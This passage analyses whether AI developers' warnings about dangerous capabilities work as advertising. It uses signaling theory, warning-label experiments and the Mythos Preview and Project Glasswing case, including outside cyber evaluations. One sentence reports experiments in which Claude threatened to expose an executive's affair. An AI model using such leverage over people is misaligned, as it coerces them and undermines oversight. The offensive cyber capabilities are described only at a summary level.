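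His example is a box that can hold 100 apples. If the seller says it contains at least six, a buyer should conclude it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty. Knowing this, every seller with apples in the box has a reason to state the full number.

A suspicious reader would take "we cannot rule out that the model can do this" to mean that no test had shown it could, because a developer that wanted to look powerful would have described a demonstration if it had one. OpenAI's announcements about Astra fit this reading, since the company described specific attacks once its new tests had produced some.

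But Grossman's argument depends on sellers losing almost nothing by disclosing. Apple sellers have no good reason to hide how many apples they have, but AI developers have a good reason to withhold details, because working attack code or a laboratory protocol would help the people they are warning about. A reader therefore can't tell whether a vague warning comes from a responsible company with a frightening result or from a company with no result worth reporting, so bluffers escape the suspicion that would otherwise force them to prove their claims.

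Readers also have limited attention. In Milgrom's model, a salesman can hide test results but cannot falsify them, and the buyer can absorb only a few. The salesman shows the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest result shown. A system card may report dozens of tests, while a headline has room for one. When results are mixed, as they were for ChatGPT agent, a company would publicize the improvements if it wanted to impress buyers, or the tests that showed no improvement if it wanted to calm regulators. Even if every result in the card is accurate, a reader of the announcement could still overestimate the model's capabilities.

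When sellers cannot prove quality directly, Grossman suggests that they guarantee an outcome. A lawyer who can't prove her skill to a client can charge $10,000 if she wins the case and only $1,000 if she loses. A developer could likewise charge security customers for each genuine flaw its model finds, and would earn nothing if the model found none. The developer could hardly offer similar terms for a model's ability to help make a biological weapon, so warnings about that ability cannot have the same commercial backing as cybersecurity warnings.

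*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* notes that most theories of direct communication assume either that speakers can hide information but cannot lie, or that they can lie without penalty. Corporate warnings usually fall between these cases. A company can exaggerate, but its employees may contradict it, and a government may punish it for a false statement. It is much more likely to be caught exaggerating what happened in a particular test than what a model might do if misused.

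### Buyers and regulators hear the same warning

In private, a developer could tell buyers that its model is powerful and regulators that it is harmless. When it publishes a finding, both groups hear the same statement. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) studies how addressing both audiences at once affects a speaker's honesty.

Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a firm that deals with bond raters and a labor union. The firm always wants the highest bond rating and the lowest wage demands, so it would like the raters to think it is doing well and the union to think it is doing badly. Neither would believe what the firm said in private. A single public statement to both may be credible, because claiming to do well would raise both the rating and the wage demands, and claiming to do badly would lower both. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. It works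 if, whatever the truth is, lying would lose the firm at least as much with one audience as it gained with the other.

AI developers face a similar conflict if buyers reward capability and regulators restrict it. Suppose a strong developer gains $10 billion from buyers by convincing everyone that its model is dangerously capable. A weak developer gains only $4 billion by doing the same, because its customers leave after trying the model. Regulators impose the same cost on any developer whose model they believe is dangerous. The table shows how the result changes with that cost, again using invented figures.

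| Effect of regulation on a developer that warns | Strong developer's net gain | Weak developer's net gain | Who has a reason to warn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs $6 billion | $4 billion | −$2 billion | Only strong developers |
| None | $10 billion | $4 billion | Both |
| Costs $12 billion | −$2 billion | −$8 billion | Neither |
| Brings a benefit of $1 billion | $11 billion | $5 billion | Both |

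In this example, a warning separates strong developers from weak ones only if regulation costs more than $4 billion and less than $10 billion. In that range, weak developers don't exaggerate to buyers because regulation would cost them more than they would gain in sales, while strong developers gain enough in sales to disclose the danger anyway. If everyone expects regulators to do nothing, weak developers have no reason to hold back, and buyers have no more reason to believe a warning than a boast.

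The same happens if developers want regulation, perhaps because they expect strict rules to shut out smaller rivals. A developer would then want both audiences to believe that its model is dangerous, so concern about how one would react wouldn't stop it from exaggerating to the other. A company's public support for regulation therefore makes its warnings somewhat weaker evidence of its model's strength, unless the rules it supports would be expensive for the company.

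The range between $4 billion and $10 billion exists only because bluffing pays less than telling the truth. If weak developers also gained $10 billion, any regulation costly enough to deter them would deter strong developers too. Even with regulators, buyers still need to be able to find out eventually whether the model is any good.

A second audience can also make a speaker less honest, an effect Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. They give the example of a letter of recommendation, whose writer may be less frank if the subject will read it. Similarly, a developer might tell a security company in private exactly what its model can do, but publish a much blander account because regulators will read it too.

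Farrell and Gibbons proved that a speaker who has reason to be honest with each of two audiences separately also has reason to be honest with both in public. But their model has only two types of speaker. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, found that with three types, honest communication can work in private and still fail in public. AI models come in far more than three levels of strength, so Farrell and Gibbons's result may not hold for them. In laboratory experiments, Battaglini and Makarov, in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, found clear evidence that adding another audience changes communication between a speaker and a listener.

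A speaker sometimes does best by leaving both audiences uncertain. Farrell and Gibbons imagine a boss who knows which of two employees will get a promotion. If the boss says nothing, both may stay, hoping to get it, while an honest announcement would drive one away. A vague warning could help a developer in the same way if buyers will pay for a model that might be exceptional while regulators wait for proof. With the figures above, a strong developer would then keep the full $10 billion instead of the $4 billion that a clear warning would leave it. A weak developer would gain $4 billion, whereas under mutual discipline it would have stayed silent and gained nothing.

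OpenAI's rules partly close off this option, because a precautionary classification brings the same safeguards as a confirmed one. In that respect, classifying a model is not cheap talk. Farrell and Gibbons make a similar point about company accounts, where the profits a firm reports directly affect its tax bill, whatever the tax authorities privately believe. A High classification likewise commits OpenAI to paying for filters and monitoring. That makes the classification more credible than a press interview that mentions the same danger, but less credible than it would be if OpenAI could not rewrite its own rules.

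### What repeated false alarms do

Employers in Spence's model revise their beliefs as they see how the people they hired perform, and AI buyers can do the same. In the invented market, buyers start out expecting two out of every three warnings to come from strong developers. If they find over time that only two in seven do, they can work out that half of the weak developers are now warning. After that, a warning raises buyers' estimate of the chance that a developer is strong to only 0.29, so the weak developers' bluffs make honest warnings less believable too.

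Honest developers suffer less when buyers keep track of each company's past warnings. The job applicants Spence wrote about enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, but AI developers release new models often. A buyer can remember that one company's last three warnings led to nothing while another's led to software patches. That gives a company a reason to save its warnings for the models that deserve them. The incentive is weaker for a company that needs money now and may not be around for the next release.

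Buyers also need to be able to find out when an alarm was false. Spence notes that a mistaken belief can persist when no evidence contradicts it. In cybersecurity, defenders with access to the model may quickly see whether it finds flaws. In biology, the most likely outcome after a warning is that no attack happens, which could mean that the model was never dangerous, that the safeguards worked, or that nobody tried. An exaggerated warning can therefore keep its promotional value for years, and an accurate one that led to effective safeguards may later look like a false alarm.

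This loss of trust also affects people who have no interest in buying the model. Suppose a hospital will interrupt its work to patch its computers only if it thinks a warning is more likely than not to be justified. It acts when two warnings in three are justified, but if only two in seven are, it ignores them all and leaves its computers open to attack in the two cases where the danger is real.

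## What experiments show about warnings and perceived strength

Signaling theory assumes that people who hear a warning work out who else would have given it. Psychologists and marketing researchers have tested how people respond to warnings, mostly with medicines, cigarettes and violent television. They found that a warning can make people trust an advertisement more or buy more of the product. But they rarely asked whether the warning made the product seem stronger, and a warning can help a seller without doing so.

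| Mechanism | What the reader thinks | What it would do for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the speaker | The seller admitted a drawback, so the rest is probably true | Make the developer's other claims more credible |
| Attraction to the forbidden | Nobody should tell me to stay away from this | Make people want to try the model |
| Fading of the warning | I remember the product but not what was wrong with it | Remove the deterrent effect of the warning |
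| Danger read as potency | Anything that harmful must be powerful | Make the model seem more capable |

The criti-hype argument depends on people taking danger as a sign of power, because even its weakest version includes the claim that warnings make a model seem more powerful. The other mechanisms could add to the benefit, but people can trust a company, or be curious about a product it withholds, without thinking the product is powerful.

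### Admitting a drawback

People tend to trust speakers who argue against their own interests. In the classic experiment, by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams (1966), a criminal who argued for stronger law enforcement was very persuasive, according to Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion*. A criminal has little to gain from stricter policing, so listeners assume he means what he says. An AI company's warning would gain credibility in this way only with listeners who think the warning hurts the company. The experiment also measured whether listeners agreed with the criminal, not how formidable a criminal they thought he was.

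Advertisers do something similar when they mention a product's faults along with its benefits. *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time* (Steinhart, Carmon and Trope, 2013) cites Martin Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis of such "two-sided" advertising among the evidence that hearing both sides makes people feel better informed and more confident about a product. But a person can also become more confident that a product is mediocre.

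People may give more weight to a warning if the seller gives it voluntarily. Steinhart and colleagues tried to test this in pilot studies but couldn't, because most participants didn't believe the warning was voluntary. Readers used to compulsory cigarette labels might likewise assume that an AI company is required to publish its system card, which is increasingly true.

### The appeal of the forbidden

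In 1996, Brad Bushman and Angela Stack compared two theories about warning labels on violent television programs. The "tainted fruit" theory predicts that labels put viewers off, because viewers learn the program may be harmful, while the "forbidden fruit" theory predicts that labels attract them, because people resent being told what to watch.

*Forbidden Fruit vs. Tainted Fruit* describes three experiments, all of which supported the "forbidden fruit" theory that warnings make content more attractive. In the first, warning labels increased interest in violent programs, especially when the warning came from the U.S. Surgeon General. In the second, the labels particularly attracted people who scored high on a test of resistance to being told what to do. In the third, a label saying that a film contained violence attracted more interest when it also said "viewer discretion is advised" than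 when it only gave the information.

The effect of a warning may also depend on age. *Litmus Test of the Forbidden Fruit Effect* (Gosselt, 2012) cites an earlier overview that found high age ratings and content warnings attracted children from 8 to 17 but may have put off younger ones.

The third experiment suggests that this mechanism has little to do with most dangerous capability findings. The extra interest came from advice about what to do, whereas a system card usually informs readers without telling them to stay away. Refusing to sell them the model is closer to a prohibition. Even then, people can want to see a forbidden film without believing it is good. Adopting an AI model is also a bigger commitment than watching a film, since a company may have to rebuild part of its business around the model.

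### Warnings that lose their sting

People who distrust a message at first may come to accept it later. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, found that people initially discounted material from untrustworthy sources, but tended over time to stop associating the material with its source. Someone who dismisses a company's warning as marketing could therefore remember a month later that the model can break into computers, but forget who made the claim.

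Steinhart and colleagues found that a warning can make a product more appealing after a delay. In one of their experiments, 71 smokers in Israel saw an advertisement for a new cigarette brand, either with or without a health warning. The smokers could then order packs at $2 each, for delivery within 24 hours or in three months. The warning reduced orders for immediate delivery but increased orders for later delivery. Two other experiments, with 74 women and 76 men, had a similar pattern when people judged a product two weeks after seeing the advertisement.

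| Product and measure | Timing | With warning | Without warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes, packs ordered | Delivery within 24 hours | 0.75 | 3.00 |
| | Delivery in three months | 5.16 | 0.87 |
| Artificial sweetener, packages ordered | Immediately after the advertisement | 0.33 | 5.50 |
| | Two weeks later | 2.92 | 0.80 |
| Hair-loss medicine, rating out of 7 | Immediately after the advertisement | 3.17 | 4.29 |
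| | Two weeks later | 4.94 | 3.35 |

According to the researchers, a warning makes people worry about side effects but also makes the advertisement seem honest. Side effects are details, which matter less to people when a purchase is far off or they saw the advertisement long ago, while the impression of honesty lasts. In the hair-loss experiment, the warning made no difference to trust in the advertisement at first. After two weeks, people who had seen the warning rated the advertisement's trustworthiness at 4.88 out of 7, compared with 3.35 for those who had not.

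The team also asked 100 women what they remembered of the sweetener advertisement. Soon after they saw it, 21% of their recollections were general, such as "I saw a warning". Among women asked days later, the figure was 63%.

A fourth experiment resembles an AI company's announcement of a model it will sell later. All 34 participants saw the same advertisement for an erectile-dysfunction medicine, which included a warning about heart disease. Those who thought the medicine would go on sale the following year rated it more attractive than those who expected it soon (4.67 against 3.74 out of 7).

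These experiments are too small to settle much. The cigarette study had about 18 people in each group, so it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which is very large. A standard deviation measures how much individuals typically differ from the average. In the group that ordered an average of 5.16 packs, the standard deviation was 7.38, so a few people ordering ten or twenty packs could account for much of the result.

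The explanation also depends on the danger being incidental to what the customer is buying. Weight gain is incidental to a hair-loss medicine, but a model's skill at breaking into computers is what security customers are buying. The researchers also did not measure whether people thought the products were stronger, so the results are evidence only that warnings can increase sales through trust.

The researchers showed the cigarette advertisement to 23 marketing professors, who on average thought the product's appeal was more likely to fall over time than to rise. If marketing specialists did not foresee the delayed benefit, it is less likely that AI companies publish warnings to get it.

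### When unpleasant means strong

In *The effect of a no-pain, no-gain lay theory on product efficacy perceptions*, Kramer, Irmak and colleagues (2012) tested whether people think a medicine works better when it has an unpleasant feature. The criti-hype argument depends on this kind of inference.

In the first of three experiments, 150 students saw an advertisement saying that a cough syrup either "tastes great" or "tastes awful". They rated how effective, successful and forceful the syrup was on a seven-point scale. Students who saw the "tastes awful" version rated it about 0.9 points higher on average. The difference was larger among students who enjoyed thinking hard, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. It was 1.7 points among those well above average on this trait and close to zero among those well below.

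The second experiment used an invented allergy medicine whose side effects, vomiting and severe stomach cramps, were described as either "rare" or "common". Of the 106 students, the 31% who took allergy medicines themselves rated it 5.23 when the side effects were common and 4.39 when they were rare. The other students' ratings hardly differed. However, the result comes from only about 33 people, and the contrast between users and non-users was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

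These results are the best support in this literature for the claim that people infer power from danger. The effect appeared among people who thought harder or had more reason to care, so it is not limited to careless readers.

In the third experiment, Kramer and colleagues told 199 students that a painkiller had been on sale since either 1906 or 2006. Students with a high need for cognition rated the older product about 0.8 points more effective if it had common side effects. For the newer product, side effects made no difference. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that an unpleasant medicine stays on the market only if it works, while people may not yet have discovered that a new one doesn't. The result for the newer product is awkward for the criti-hype argument because AI developers often announce dangerous capabilities on the day a model goes on sale, when it has no record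 of satisfied customers.

Reasoning from survival also works only if the buyer suffers the unpleasantness. People who keep drinking a foul syrup must be getting something in return, but customers who keep using a model that could help an attacker may do so because the risk falls on somebody else. For an AI warning to suggest strength, people would need to hold the simpler belief that strong things have strong side effects. Kramer and colleagues speculate that people might reason about labels this way ("if it can hurt children it must be strong medicine"), but did not test it.

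People may also believe that one product has to be unpleasant to work without believing the same of another. When Listerine planned a toothpaste, consumers thought its mouthwash had to taste bad to work but toothpaste did not. Similarly, an insurer may not infer much about how well an AI model would handle insurance work from a warning about its virology capabilities.

### Experiments with warnings about AI

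Researchers have recently begun to test how warnings affect people's views of AI itself. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms changes readers' opinions, and found little effect. They also had a group read seven or eight pages of warnings about AI, and analyzed the answers of the 97 people who passed a reading test. The warnings came from three texts, one of which was Anthropic's own report on experiments in which Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair.

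After reading the warnings, people rated AI's effect on society 0.40 points worse on a five-point scale and were less confident that testing could make AI safe. Beliefs about capability changed less clearly. The share who expected AI to match or surpass doctors at managing treatment within 10 to 20 years fell from 35% to 31%. The share who expected AI to replace human experts rose by about nine percentage points, as the criti-hype argument would predict. Neither change met the researchers' standard of evidence.

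The study had no matched control group for the warnings. But other participants read neutral articles about AI, and their opinion of its effect on society improved slightly, so answering the questions twice probably doesn't explain the drop. The main limitation is that the questions were about AI in general, and mostly about its future. Hou and colleagues did not ask whether readers thought Claude was better than rival products or whether they would pay for it.

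Other experiments test warnings about a chatbot's faults. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people used a chatbot, some with a banner above the conversation. Banners warning that the chatbot was sycophantic, meaning it tended to flatter and agree with users, reduced trust in its performance by 0.11 standard deviations and made people slightly less likely to say they would return.

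In *Safety Nudges* (2026), chatbot users received real-time messages about risks. Afterward they judged the answers less consistently correct, but their overall trust in chatbots hardly changed. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), another team registered the prediction that explaining the risks of AI would reduce trust in its health information.

Flattery and mistakes make a chatbot worse, so these results are weak evidence about warnings that a model is too capable. They do suggest that a company concerned only with its image would rather publicize a model's dangerous strengths than its faults.

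### An experiment that would test the argument

None of these AI studies compared a skill presented as a danger with the same skill presented as an achievement. That comparison is essential because a dangerous capability finding both reports a skill and warns about it. If people think more highly of a model after reading that it broke into a browser, they may be responding to the break-in rather than the warning.

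A direct test could divide people into four groups. One would read an ordinary description of a model. Another would also read that the model had found two previously unknown software flaws, presented as an achievement. A third would read the same fact presented as a danger, and the last would read only that the developer could not rule out such an ability. The difference in perceived strength between the achievement and danger groups would be the effect of the warning.

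Participants would then predict how well the model would do on security problems and on unrelated office work, with a cash prize for accuracy. They would also choose between real subscriptions. The researchers could repeat the questions two weeks later to look for the delayed effect. They could also tell half of each group that the finding came from an independent institute, to see whether the source matters. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one in the sycophancy study, they would need about 1,300 people in each group.

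Such an experiment could separate the effect and incentive versions of the argument. If the danger group expected better performance but bought fewer subscriptions, the warning would have made the model seem more powerful but reduced the company's sales.

### Buyers who can run their own tests

Even a clear result from individual consumers might not apply to the companies that buy AI in bulk. Medicines are unusually hard to judge. As Kramer and colleagues point out, patients often can't tell whether one worked, because they might have recovered anyway. They have to rely on clues such as taste. An insurer considering an AI model, by contrast, can test it on a thousand old claims and compare the model's decisions with those its staff made.

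The invented market from the discussion of signaling shows how much a test like this could matter. In that example, a warning raised a buyer's estimate of the probability that a developer had an exceptional model from 0.2 to 0.67. Suppose the buyer then runs a trial that exceptional models pass 90% of the time and ordinary ones pass 5% of the time.

| Buyer's estimate that the model is exceptional | Heard the warning | Heard nothing |
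|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| After the model passes | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| After the model fails | 0.17 | 0.03 |

The warning still has some influence after the trial, but much less than before. A buyer who heard the warning and then saw the model fail would think less of the model than a buyer who knew nothing about it.

Expertise alone might not keep corporate buyers from reading a warning as a sign of strength. Kramer and colleagues suggest that sellers could mention a product's drawbacks in magazines read by experts, who tend to be more involved in the subject and so more likely to make that inference. A warning could also influence which models a company tests, since trials take staff time and few buyers will try every model. Buyers without access to a restricted model cannot test it, so they have to rely on reports from its developer and the selected users.

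## Withheld and restricted releases

When a company says its model is too dangerous to release and withholds it, most people cannot test the claim. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, and Anthropic did it in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Critics called both announcements publicity stunts. OpenAI reported little sign of the misuse it had feared by the time it released GPT-2 in full, but outside testers confirmed much of what Anthropic had said about Mythos Preview.

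### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a news story for several paragraphs in a similar style, given its opening. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others online and produce spam in bulk. It published a paper, some samples and a much smaller version of the model, but held back the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). OpenAI described this as an experiment in responsible disclosure.

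Over the next nine months OpenAI released the model in stages, so that it could watch for misuse before releasing a larger version. The first version had 124 million parameters. OpenAI released one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November.

Many researchers objected. Anima Anandkumar, who led machine learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping the model, spreading fear and making the work harder to reproduce. Withholding GPT-2 did little to stop a determined spammer, because the model was mostly a larger version of a design OpenAI had already published. In August 2019 two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a copy of the full model that they had trained themselves. When OpenAI released the original in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

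This doesn't prove that the warning was insincere or unreasonable. OpenAI was guessing how people would use a new tool, and nine months is a short time to find out. But the company gave up very little by waiting, because it had no commercial product to sell in early 2019.

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares the two cases. It says that OpenAI promoted GPT-2's abilities while withholding the model, and that the world then greeted its successor, GPT-3, with unprecedented enthusiasm. That enthusiasm is weak evidence that the warning worked as advertising, since GPT-3 was a far better model and would have attracted attention anyway.

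### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

A misconfigured publishing system exposed a draft blog post on Anthropic's Mythos Preview about two weeks before the company announced the model, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. The draft called the model "a step change" in AI performance.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the official announcement, followed on April 7. The company claimed that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. It said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic had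 reported both to the software's maintainers, who had already fixed them.

Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. Instead it started Project Glasswing, which let selected organizations use the model to look for flaws in their own software and in open-source software. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. It also gave $4 million to open-source organizations, whose volunteers would have to deal with many of the flaws.

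Access widened over the following six months. Prices are per million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads (input) and writes (output).

| Date in 2026 | Who could use the models | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Twelve launch partners, counting Anthropic itself, and more than 40 other organizations | Defensive work only; up to $100 million in free credits, then $25 for input and $125 for output |
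| June 2 | About 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries | Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements |
| June 9 | The public got Fable 5, a related model; vetted partners got Mythos 5 | $10 for input and $50 for output; Fable 5 blocked high-risk requests about cybersecurity and biology |
| October 6 | Security professionals could apply to a program with three levels of access | Glasswing members moved to its "Specialized Access" level |

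Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, that releasing Mythos-level abilities to everyone would require safeguards that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built. But one week later it released Fable 5. In *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, Nolan (2026) quotes Dianne Na Penn, the company's head of product management for research, as saying that Anthropic now felt more confident in its guardrails. Nolan also points out that Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before the release.

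The two statements are compatible if Anthropic meant different things by a release. On June 2 it was writing about letting everyone use the cyber skills safely, which requires software that can tell attackers from defenders. Fable 5 avoids much of that problem by turning away risky requests and passing most of them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Blocking a subject is easier than judging who is asking about it, although the filter must still resist attempts to trick it. Penn conceded that the filter would also block some harmless requests at first.

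### The case that the announcement was promotional

Anthropic presented Project Glasswing much like a new product. The project had its own web page, a name taken from a butterfly with transparent wings, charts of the model's test scores, comments from well-known partners and a price. In a video on the page, Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher affiliated with Anthropic, said he had found more bugs in a few weeks with the model than in the rest of his life. Anthropic also published a 244-page system card, its first for a model it was not putting on general sale.

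In Mashable's *Is Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing a PR stunt?* (2026), Tal Kollender, who runs the security company Remedio, calls this "brilliant corporate theater". She argues that the label "too dangerous to release" creates mystique and signals power to investors. She thinks the industry already has plenty of tools for finding flaws, and that the new model automates the work on a much larger scale. She accepts that the danger is real but objects to how it is presented.

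Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer, objected that Anthropic had announced thousands of flaws without giving the rate of false positives (reported flaws that don't exist), comparing the model with existing security tools, or saying how much checking people had done by hand. A tool with many false positives may waste more of its users' time than it saves. Khlaaf told Mashable that the "purposely vague language" made her wonder whether Anthropic was seeking more investment. She added that withholding the model let the company present itself as a public servant while keeping experts from checking its claims.

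Anthropic had a legitimate reason to keep the details of unfixed flaws secret. It instead released cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from documents, which it can use later to prove that it had the details in April. No one can answer Khlaaf's questions from these hashes, but Anthropic could have published an error rate or a comparison with older tools without describing any unpatched flaw.

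In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, Newport disputed the claim that Mythos Preview was much better than its predecessors. Anthropic had already said that Opus 4.6, released in February, found more than 500 serious, previously unknown flaws. On one cybersecurity benchmark, Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% and Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, which he considered solid progress but not a nightmarish leap. He also cited reports that small, cheap models could find the same flaws Anthropic had advertised.

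The small-model evidence was weaker than he made it sound. A reader pointed out under his article that two of the reports he cited described the same experiment by AISLE, a security company. AISLE had given the small models the faulty piece of code directly, often with a hint about what to look for, whereas Mythos Preview had to search entire programs, which is much harder. AISLE itself described its results as an upper limit on what the small models could do in an unaided search.

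Another argument for the promotional reading is that Anthropic could have done the same work quietly, by signing up partners in private and leaving the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) to publish an assessment. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before April 7, so the search for flaws did not depend on publicity. Div Garg, an AI researcher at Stanford, told Mashable that one could argue no public announcement was necessary, although he thought limiting access was exactly what a company should do in such a case.

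By April, though, complete secrecy was no longer possible, because the leak had already made the model news. A public warning could also help companies outside the program prepare for a flood of security updates, and let volunteers who maintain open-source software learn of the program and apply for access. These are good reasons for an announcement, but they don't explain the video or the partners' praise.

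Anthropic could also easily have waited six days, until AISI published its results on April 13. The first description of the model's powers could then have come from a body with nothing to sell, and the partners could have kept looking for flaws in the meantime. Anthropic's decision not to wait is modest evidence that it wanted to give the first description itself, though it might also have been in a hurry after the leak.

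### Was Anthropic short of computing capacity?

Some skeptics suspect that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it didn't have enough chips to serve everyone. If so, the warning would look much worse, because the company would have presented a shortage as a moral decision.

The prices fit this explanation. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, and Mythos Preview cost five times as much as Opus 4.8. A model priced that high may well have been expensive to run, but Anthropic might also have charged that much because security teams would pay it. A company short of capacity can also raise its price to reduce demand, without alarming people about its model.

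YouTube Summaries' *Claude Mythos launch hype and Project Glasswing* (2026) outlines a video by a commentator called forrestknight, who argues that the talk of danger was mainly meant to attract attention and raise Anthropic's valuation. He notes that the public release came only after Anthropic had raised money at a valuation of $965 billion, filed for its share offering and leased Colossus 1, a computing facility belonging to its rival xAI. But Anthropic says it was improving its safeguards during the same two months. Both explanations are consistent with a release in about June, so the order of events doesn't show which is right.

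Anthropic's June release, Fable 5, is more informative. It treated questions about software flaws differently from questions about subjects such as tax law, and in October security professionals still had to apply for cyber capabilities that other users could not get. A chip shortage might explain why the public waited two months for help with ordinary tasks, but it cannot explain why the cyber restrictions continued after that, because a shortage gives a company no reason to treat questions differently by subject.

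At Anthropic's list price, the $100 million in free credits buys 800 billion tokens of output, which is a lot to give away if chips are scarce. But the credits were a fixed amount spread over many organizations and several months, while public demand would have had no such limit. The company could have been both short of capacity and worried about attackers, and only its records from that spring would show how much each mattered.

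### What outside testers found

AISI had access to the model and no stake in its sales. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The second simulates an attack on a company's network, with 32 steps from the first look around to complete control. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours.

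Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulated attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. It also completed more steps on average than the next-best model, and that measure uses more of the data.

The network was also easier to attack than most real ones. The model started with access to it, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model got stuck in another simulation, which was based on industrial equipment. AISI later tested a newer version of the model, which finished both simulations.

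The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) made its own comparison, using a test in which models try to turn known flaws into working attacks in a controlled setting. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports the scores. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 such tests into one index. Its report *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a range of 3 to 13 months.

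| Measure | Mythos Preview | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, expert-level exercises solved | 73% | None solved by any model before April 2025 |
| AISI, average steps completed in the 32-step attack | 22 | Opus 4.6: 16 |
| AISI, 32-step attacks finished | 3 of 10, then 6 of 10 for a newer version | OpenAI's GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 |
| CAISI, share of attack goals achieved, as given by Mosk | 57.2% | GPT-5.5: 40.7%; Opus 4.8: 38.1%; GLM-5.2, a Chinese model: 21.4% |
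| Epoch AI, months ahead of trend | 7 | GPT-5.5: 2 to 3 |

These results contradict the claim that Mythos Preview was only a slightly better Opus, at least for exploiting flaws. Epoch AI was much less sure about the model's skill at finding them. In April, 21 large organizations reported 142% more serious flaws than their 2025 average, and in May they reported 262% more. But Anthropic was paying for an enormous search at the time, so the increase doesn't show how good the model was at finding flaws.

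Mythos Preview faced a harder test in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, because its maintainers had already searched the code with several AI tools. Of the five problems the model reported, one was a real flaw of low severity and four were false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools. Curl is one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary software, but it suggests that older models could already find much of what Mythos Preview found. Epoch AI thought the new model's advantage was more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws were serious than in finding flaws.

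Some of the figures Khlaaf had asked for came out later. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Reveals Claude Mythos AI Helped Discover More Than 10,000 Vulnerabilities* reports 6,202 suspected serious flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers had confirmed 1,726 findings as genuine, 1,094 of them serious, and developers had fixed 97. The confirmed and suspected counts would give an error rate only if reviewers had checked every suspected flaw. Still, more than a thousand confirmed serious flaws would be hard to dismiss as marketing.

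### Mosk's study of disclosed flaws

Thomas Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, looked for the effects of Project Glasswing in public records. When a company discloses a software flaw, the flaw usually gets an entry in an international list, with a date, the affected product and often the name of whoever found it. If Mythos Preview was as useful as Anthropic claimed, companies with it should have started disclosing more flaws than companies without it.

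Other AI tools were also improving, so simply comparing the number of flaws before and after April would be misleading. Mosk instead used difference-in-differences, subtracting the growth in disclosures at firms without access from the growth at 13 firms with it (the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May). His main comparison group was 267 Chinese firms, because Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025. The remaining difference is the effect of access, provided that disclosures would otherwise have grown at the same rate in both groups.

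From October 2025 to September 2026, disclosures at the firms with access rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 additional flaws per firm each month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times. Mosk found no effect when he repeated the analysis with a false start date one year earlier, so the two groups had not already been diverging in that period.

He also checked whether companies were just publishing old flaws they had held back. The evidence suggested they weren't, since the typical time between registering a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22. Flaws credited to the companies' own security teams rose from about four per firm each month to 32. Only those teams had the model, so this increase is the most direct sign that it helped.

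Attackers might have used the extra disclosures to find targets. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of these firms' flaws within a month of disclosure, and that share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms. Most of the fall came from flaws that attackers were already using when the company disclosed them. However, the number of exploited flaws did not change, and the share can fall simply because companies disclose more flaws. For example, if attackers exploit 7 of 500 flaws before the launch and 7 of 1,100 after it, the share falls by more than half. Mosk calls the decline "suggestive", and his figures are too imprecise to exclude a moderate rise or fall in attacks.

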